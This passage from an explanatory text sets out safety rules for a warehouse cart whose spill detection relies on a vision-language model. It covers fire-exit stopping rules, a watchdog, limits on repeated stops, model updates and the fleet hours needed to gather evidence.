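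For the third claim, the designers have to decide what "more cautious" means in each part of the building. Stopping is usually cautious in an aisle, but not in front of a fire exit. If the path is clear there, the cart should slow down and continue to the nearest permitted stopping place, keeping its scanner active. If a hazard blocks the path, it should stop and call a person at once. The company should also limit repeated stops. For example, after five VLM-triggered stops in an hour, the cart could call a person and stay at low speed until someone has found the cause.

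If no recent valid answer arrives from the VLM, a watchdog slows the cart and then stops it in a permitted place, which supports the fourth claim. After any stop, the VLM can withdraw its own request but cannot override the scanner. These rules are simple enough for engineers to test without knowing how the VLM reaches its answers.

The same structure makes updates easier to manage. If a new version of the VLM catches half as many spills, all five claims can still be true because none of them depends on its recall. The cart would be less safe, though, so the company should still measure recall. If a new version raises the number of needless stops from 36 to 360 an hour, the company needs to recheck the third claim.

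Records from normal work could eventually support a case for credit. If each of 20 carts encountered a different spill every 100 hours, the fleet would encounter 103 spills in about 515 hours, or three weeks of continuous work. The company would need floor inspections or another independent check to find the spills the VLM missed, and would have to keep the same model version throughout.
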